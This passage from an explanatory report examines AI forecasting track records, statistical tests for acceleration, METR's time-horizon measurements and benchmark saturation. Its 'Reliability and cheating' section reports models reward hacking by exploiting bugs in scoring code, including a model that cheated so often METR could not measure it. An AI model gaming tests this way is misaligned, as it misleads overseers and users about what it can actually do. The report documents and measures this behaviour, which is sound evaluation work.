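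That is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's newsletter pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the three previous leaders had each solved a different one. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, about three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The benchmark's problems also change every few months, so a later model may score lower on a harder set, although the institute will count the result as at least 33%.

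### The AI 2027 scenario

The most ambitious forecast that has been publicly graded is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes how AI companies might automate their own programming in 2027 and reach superintelligence within the year. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated how fast each measurable quantity was moving compared with the scenario and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

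That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In a later re-evaluation, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 70–90%.

The separate predictions differ more than the average suggests:

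- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up research at AI companies less than the scenario had claimed, mainly because the project had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

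METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Growth was therefore well behind the published forecast, but the project can fairly reply that it had intended a different curve, which growth roughly matched.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the SWE-bench prediction more favorably, calling it remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September. The best score AI Digest accepted for the whole year was lower, at 80.9%, probably because it counted only single attempts. Companies often publish a second, higher score for which the model may try a problem several times.

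The AI Futures Project calculates that even if progress continued at only 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, the passage from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. AI is progressing more slowly than AI 2027 predicted but much faster than superforecasters predicted in 2022. The project's members moved their dates later during 2025. Then, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

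Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has also been graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. Because half of the predictions have no verdict yet, the scorecard is not yet much evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

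### Forecasts that came too early

*2025 in AI predictions* collects several predictions that had not come true by the end of 2025. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a 50% forecast but far better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does.

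Older examples are better known. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years are nearly up, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton based his advice on a forecast about reading scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had no robotaxi service.

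Large groups of forecasters have also pushed dates back. Metaculus asks its users when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and their median date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when the site listed it as August 2028. The definition probably explains some of this. As Alexander describes it, the system must pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, hold a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's, and explain its choices. One system has to meet every condition, so the date depends on whichever ability arrives last.

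### Scores, sales and social effects

These examples suggest that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and revenue but overestimate products and social effects. Similarly, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. However, revenue has exceeded forecasts, which contradicts his claim about usefulness, at least if customers pay for AI because it is useful to them.

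The sample is too small to establish the pattern. The revenue evidence comes mainly from one year and a few companies, and the evidence on social effects includes a single Gallup question about the country's most important problem. The failed products are an even worse sample, because people remember Musk's robotaxis for not appearing. Surprising successes are memorable too, so sceptics who list broken promises and enthusiasts who list beaten benchmarks both make the mistake of relying on memorable cases.

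The forecasts also came from different groups. Generalists with little special interest in AI made many of the low forecasts of 2021 and 2022, whereas readers of an AI newsletter made the good ones for 2025. We can't tell from this whether benchmark scores became easier to predict, the newsletter's readers understood them better, or enthusiasts happened to be right that year. One small clue is that respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later.

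The best-supported conclusion is that most forecasters, including some experts, underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. Later errors have no consistent direction, though not all recent ones have been small. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, made new forecasts in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast of the 50% time horizon for the year already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She at first thought AI had already proved this wrong, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous.

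*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If all the groups answered the same questions, researchers could tell whether differences in accuracy came from the questions or the forecasters. The tournaments would also need some questions about tasks on which nobody expects much progress, because otherwise forecasters would have few chances to be too optimistic.

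## What it means for progress to accelerate

AI progress is accelerating only if each year adds more than the last on some stated scale. Progress can beat a forecast without accelerating.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the formula is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d, which is the equation of a straight line with a slope of 1/d. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, a constant doubling time therefore makes a straight line, however short the doubling time is. Acceleration on this scale means that d shrinks and the line bends upwards.

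Starting from one hour, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.3 hours after one year and 35 after three. One that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year and 512 after three. The second is then nearly fifteen times as long as the first, but neither has accelerated, because their doubling times stayed constant. An accelerating horizon might double every seven months for 18 months and then every four months for the next 18, reaching about 134 hours.

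The doubling time can also shrink gradually. Suppose a one-hour horizon takes seven months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year the horizon is 3.4 hours, compared with 3.3 if the doubling time had stayed at seven months, a difference too small to measure. After three years it is about 116 hours instead of 35. The doubling times add up to only 70 months (7 divided by 0.1), so the formula gives an infinite horizon in under six years. Something would have to stop such growth earlier, but some people expect doubling times to shrink for a while. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common argument that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. One of his readers replied that doing well on projects of several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer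 ready to direct one that lasts for years.

### How the answer depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, contrasts measures of AI with thermometers. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one point on a benchmark is always the same increase in ability. At best, the scores rank the models correctly. Any rescaling that keeps this ranking is then equally legitimate, and a nonlinear one can turn steady progress into accelerating or slowing progress.

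A hypothetical company releases a new version of its model every January, each one point higher in ability than the last. Each point doubles the model's time horizon. The company tests every version on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, where the score is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − ability)), a common formula for the chance of a correct answer.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon (hours) | Square root of ability | Benchmark score |
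|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 2.24 | 88% |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 2.45 | 95% |

The versions rank in the same order in every column, but the horizon grows by more hours each year, while the square root grows by less. The benchmark score follows an S-curve because at first nearly all the questions are too hard for a little extra ability to help, and by the end few are left to get right. Someone who saw only the first three years of benchmark scores would conclude that progress was accelerating, while the last three years alone would suggest that it was stalling.

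Hours look like a more natural scale than points, since they have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, an exponential rise in the time horizon reflects a steady rise in ability.

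Even when the time horizon grows by the same multiple, AI may not have improved by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

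### Testing for a change of pace

Two joined lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one straight line, because they can have the same slope. Researchers therefore check whether adding a bend improves the fit by more than the extra flexibility alone would.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures acceleration as a change in the slope of scores over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI kept only the models that set a new record, 17 in four years, and fitted a straight line to their scores. Then, for each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that met at that date. The date with the smallest total squared error was 8 April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.85 times the slope before.

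The two lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the break date), and the single line has two. Epoch AI corrected for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Apart from a constant,

BIC = n · ln(E/n) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of points, E is the total squared error and k is the number of adjustable numbers. A lower value is better. The single line scored 50.4 and the two lines 47.0, which Epoch AI converts into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as probable if there was a break. Someone who had thought a single line four times as likely as a break should now give the break a probability of about 59%.

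Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on many random resamples of its data. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The data support a speed-up, but its size and date are very uncertain.

The date matters because Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after that entire interval. A user of the forum LessWrong noticed the same problem in METR's data. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the user repeatedly deleted a random fifth of the points, and the median break fell in late April 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause. If they brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, fitting two lines that have to meet would place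 the break before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump would make the break appear about five months too early.

Choosing the date after seeing the data also makes false alarms more likely. A researcher who tests one date, fixed in advance, might accept a 5% risk of finding a break that isn't there. If they tested ten dates and the tests were independent, the risk would rise to about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is between 5% and 40%.

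The best way to check an apparent acceleration is to collect new data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report suggested from only six data points that progress had sped up in 2024. An update with later models and more tasks then supported this. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox puts the new doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from seven, but adds that the speed-up is less clear at a success rate of 80%.

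The same few data points can suggest opposite futures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They minimised the squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. An error of 10% on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total, while an error of 50% on GPT-4's five minutes adds about 6. Their curve is also symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly an hour and a half, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their paper, reached about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues presented the curve to warn that forecasts are fragile, not to make one of their own, but their curve is fragile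 too.

A stricter test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also checked that frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was. Three of four measures showed acceleration. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump and a steeper slope for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate.

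A single jump can look like a new trend. Suppose an index rises by one point a month, jumps by five points when an unusually good model appears, and then goes back to one point a month. A line drawn from two months before the jump to two months after it rises nine points in four months, more than twice the usual rate.

This problem arose with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. Todd estimated that the model showed about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, but he thought a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run more likely than a lasting change. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, put that model only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend, which looked like a return to the old pace. In November, however, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards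 Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models no longer fitted a single jump and pointed to a steeper slope.

Even a clear bend in the scores may result from how the tests are built. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and a long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on each step raises its chance of completing twenty steps from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks, and Lewis finds the bend at about that point. He makes a similar argument about the ECI, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do.

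Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. It fits the results from WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, but WeirdML is a single benchmark. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may also have shown no acceleration because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Researchers could test Lewis's argument by recalculating each model's ECI using only benchmarks that existed before that model's release.

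### The frontier, one company and society

A company's progress can accelerate while the best model improves at a constant rate. Suppose the leading company's model gains 10 points a year, going from 100 to 130 in three years, while a rival's model starts at 70 and gains 8, then 20, then 30 points. The rival's model goes from 98 to 128 in the third year, almost the same range that took the leader three years to cover, and this comparison holds however the points are scaled. The best model still gains only 10 points a year. The rival could catch up by copying published methods and hiring the leader's staff, but these will help it less once it has caught up.

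METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet Epoch AI describes the frontier as rising in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 ECI points a year. Part of the difference could be Anthropic catching up, since Todd notes that it had lagged on the ECI. But METR's estimate also included unreleased models, which the public frontier leaves out, and the two indices use different benchmarks.

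An industry's revenue growth can speed up even if no company's does. If one company's annual revenue starts at $10 billion and triples every year, and another's starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it. Todd thinks something similar explains much of the recent acceleration in AI revenue, because Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI and become a larger share of the industry.

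AI's effects on society can accelerate even when models improve at a steady pace. If customers will only use the imaginary company's model once it scores 80%, the company sells nothing during four years of steady progress and then makes many sales in the fifth. Lewis thinks AI agents have already transformed much of programming, although time horizons stayed on trend while this happened. Conversely, a model that already does a job well enough can improve faster every year without changing how anyone does that job.

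## The length of tasks that AI can complete

People who argue that AI is speeding up cite METR's chart of time horizons more than any other evidence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors search the chart for signs that the boom is accelerating or tapering off. Each point is based on about a thousand attempts by one model at software tasks, and on how long people took to do the same tasks.

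### From tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has since expanded the set of tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. A long task has to be one piece of work that can't simply be divided among several people. METR explains that debugging a complex system may qualify, because each repair reveals a new fault, but a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are just a one-hour task done a thousand times.

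METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). These people start with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time, so a "two-hour task" may take them much less than two hours.

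The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The other adjustable number, β, is the steepness of the curve, or how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable. It counts a family of 16 similar tasks as only four, so that no one kind of task dominates. Solving the formula for t gives the task length at any other success rate:

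t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On a three-hour task, β × (ln 12 − ln 3) is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83, which gives a 70% chance of success. On a 24-hour task, the chance is 40%. For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

The 12 hours measure how hard the work is that Opus 4.6 can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's odds of success also vary among 12-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

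### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

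In the table below, the pre-correction values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The post-correction values come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | – | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8 h) | – | Before |
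| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4 h) | – | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0 h) | – | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2 h) | – | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min | After |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min | After |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min | After |
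| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 3.1 h | After |

METR calculates the confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and from the model's attempts, then refitting the curve each time. These intervals are so wide that small differences between models are meaningless. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the results are. Which model ranks higher can also depend on the success rate used. For example, Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon.

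The rise since 2023 is far larger than these errors. The bottom of Mythos Preview's interval is still 74 times the top of GPT-4's.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR's published doubling times for the 50% horizon range from about three months to more than six. Most of the variation comes from the choice of starting year and from METR's switch in January 2026 from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228.

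| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, 131 days by about 7, and 89 days by about 17. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the starting year is later, as it would be if progress had sped up. But a later start leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no interval for its figures since 2024.

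The new tasks made growth look faster over the same years. When the tasks changed, METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This cut the implied doubling time over the 29 months between the two releases from about 188 days to about 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR could not easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, and kept its old estimates for them.

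The choice of tasks also affects whether the data rule out a steady trend. The long-run doubling time of 196 days is within the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 on the old tasks (129 to 211 days), but above the interval on the new ones (107 to 161 days).

After the March correction, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, which is why people often say that horizons double about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The institute also measures progress on its own cybersecurity tasks, and recent models exceeded the earlier trend on those too. This is some evidence that the speed-up is not limited to METR's tasks.

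The faster pace may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies have been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate, so one source of the faster growth disappears.

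### Too few long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails and plenty that it passes. Mythos Preview passes so many that in May 2026 METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near this limit, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Barry tested this by editing Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will pass almost every very easy task, so a few careless failures on those tasks make METR's fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls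 to 50% at a longer task length.

Barry also tried other curves. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same steepness for every model, and implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

*How to game the METR plot* raised this objection before these models were released, arguing that the 2025 readings depended mainly on just 14 tasks. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. A company that trained its model on the few kinds of task in that range could raise the model's score a lot without making it much better at other tasks.

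METR has since increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measurements of how long people took for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Barry calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Even within that range, a task estimated at eight hours could take as little as two hours or as long as 32. These errors do not cancel out among the tasks with the longest estimates, because many of those estimates will be too high.

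These problems mostly lower the newest readings:

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The correction for errors is so uncertain that Barry can't rule out an adjustment of zero. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from machine-learning research problems whose text is public. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5, which could mean it had seen them in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

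Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the recent rate. This has little effect on the claim that AI is improving fast, but a large effect on any claim about what happened in the last few months. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, writes that systematic errors in timing would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But errors in the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point he credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

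Suppose Mythos Preview's true horizon is half the published one and the other estimates are right. If GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, the doubling time from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview rises only from 5.8 months to 6.2. Over the less than five months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it rises from about 2.5 months to 5.4, so most of the sudden speed-up disappears.

### Reliability and cheating

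In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus repeats his objection to the 50% standard and adds that AI still has plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at the 80% standard. The 80% horizons in the table are a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. Their ratio depends only on β, so it stays the same as long as β does. On this view, a stricter standard delays each milestone but does not change the trend. For example, Mythos Preview has an 80% chance of completing tasks of about three hours. GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, had a 50% chance of completing slightly longer tasks, so the delay in this case was about eight months.

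This reply is weaker than it looks because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one. A model that improves on very hard tasks may even get a lower 80% horizon, because its new successes make the whole curve shallower. Kwa also mentions tasks that would only be worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences or mistakes are hard to spot.

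METR cannot say what length of task AI can complete 99% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring this 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass because they were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Marcus is right that nobody has such data, so METR's chart gives no evidence either way about progress at 99% reliability.

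Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. A program scores the tasks, so a model can sometimes exploit a bug in the scoring code instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's reviewers look for these runs and rescore them. Metavert reports that in METR's May 2026 risk assessment, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

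In June 2026, METR could not settle on a 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. The horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It solves three without cheating, fails two without cheating and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops the five runs and 80% if they count as successes. The estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time could therefore be shorter or longer than these tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer who needs working software, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that finds a shortcut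 might also have been able to do the task properly.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people timed are a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

His objection to the sample would mainly affect how long the horizons are. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. If every task took half as long, every horizon would also be halved, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the percentage error varied with the length of the task.

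Witkin's objection to the tasks is stronger, and METR accepts much of it. Its original paper lists ways the tasks differ from real work: they do not involve working with or competing against other people, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR leaves out work that depends on judgement because a program must be able to mark the result. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

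Code that passes automatic tests may also not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of real software projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that 80% horizons on those companies' own work are minutes rather than hours.

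METR responds that tidy tasks can still reveal a trend. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of growth, though with less reliable data. But horizons for visual tasks on a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were bad at identifying what was on the screen.

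However, the time a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between the price of a job and the models' success, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. The choice of tasks may also bias the chart, because benchmark designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If models improve fastest on such tasks, the chart will overstate how fast they improve on others.

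### What METR can still measure

METR's tracker has not kept up with the newest models. According to Metavert, as of early October 2026 the tracker's last logged update was on 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. In its May risk assessment, METR judged that AI companies' best internal models had probably reached 50% horizons of 16 hours or more, and 80% horizons of three to four hours, by early 2026. There has been no reliable new measurement since then to show whether the pace has changed.

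Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. According to a comment quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, researchers spent several years of combined working time collecting even the present, incomplete set of measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. The commenter expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of the tasks while the results become less meaningful, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. Possible substitutes for timed experiments include training AI models to estimate how long a task would take, or using records of ordinary work.

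METR has begun to add other kinds of evidence. In April 2026 it reported early results from MirrorCode, in which AI agents completed programming tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. This suggests that agents can do harder tasks than METR's main collection can measure, though copying an existing program is an unusually well-defined job. In July METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how well an agent optimises something, and tried it on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In a report of 20 November 2026, METR examined models' strengths in AI research, the limits of their judgement and their costs. It concluded that their ability to do this research is rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

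METR's existing tasks may still be useful for measuring the 80% horizon for about another year. If the 50% horizon grew from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, it would reach 57 hours by April 2027 if it doubled every seven months and 139 hours if it doubled every four. Both are far beyond METR's longest task, so METR could not tell them apart with its present tasks. The 80% horizon would reach about 10 hours at the slower rate and 25 at the faster one. Both are within the range of the tasks, but METR would have to distinguish them with the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, most of which nobody has timed.

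## Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores are more up to date than METR's time horizons, because AI companies report them with nearly every new model. People who think AI progress is speeding up often point to tests that models saturated much sooner than the benchmarks' designers intended. Globaia, a website that plots trends in AI, claims that "benchmarks designed to hold for a decade are falling in months". Epoch AI says benchmarks usually last one to three years.

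This argument has two weaknesses. Scores can rise for reasons other than improved ability, and models can quickly reach near-top scores on a benchmark even when progress is steady.

### Three benchmarks that fell quickly

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is a collection of original mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. Tier 4, the hardest, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI replaced these with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September and then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

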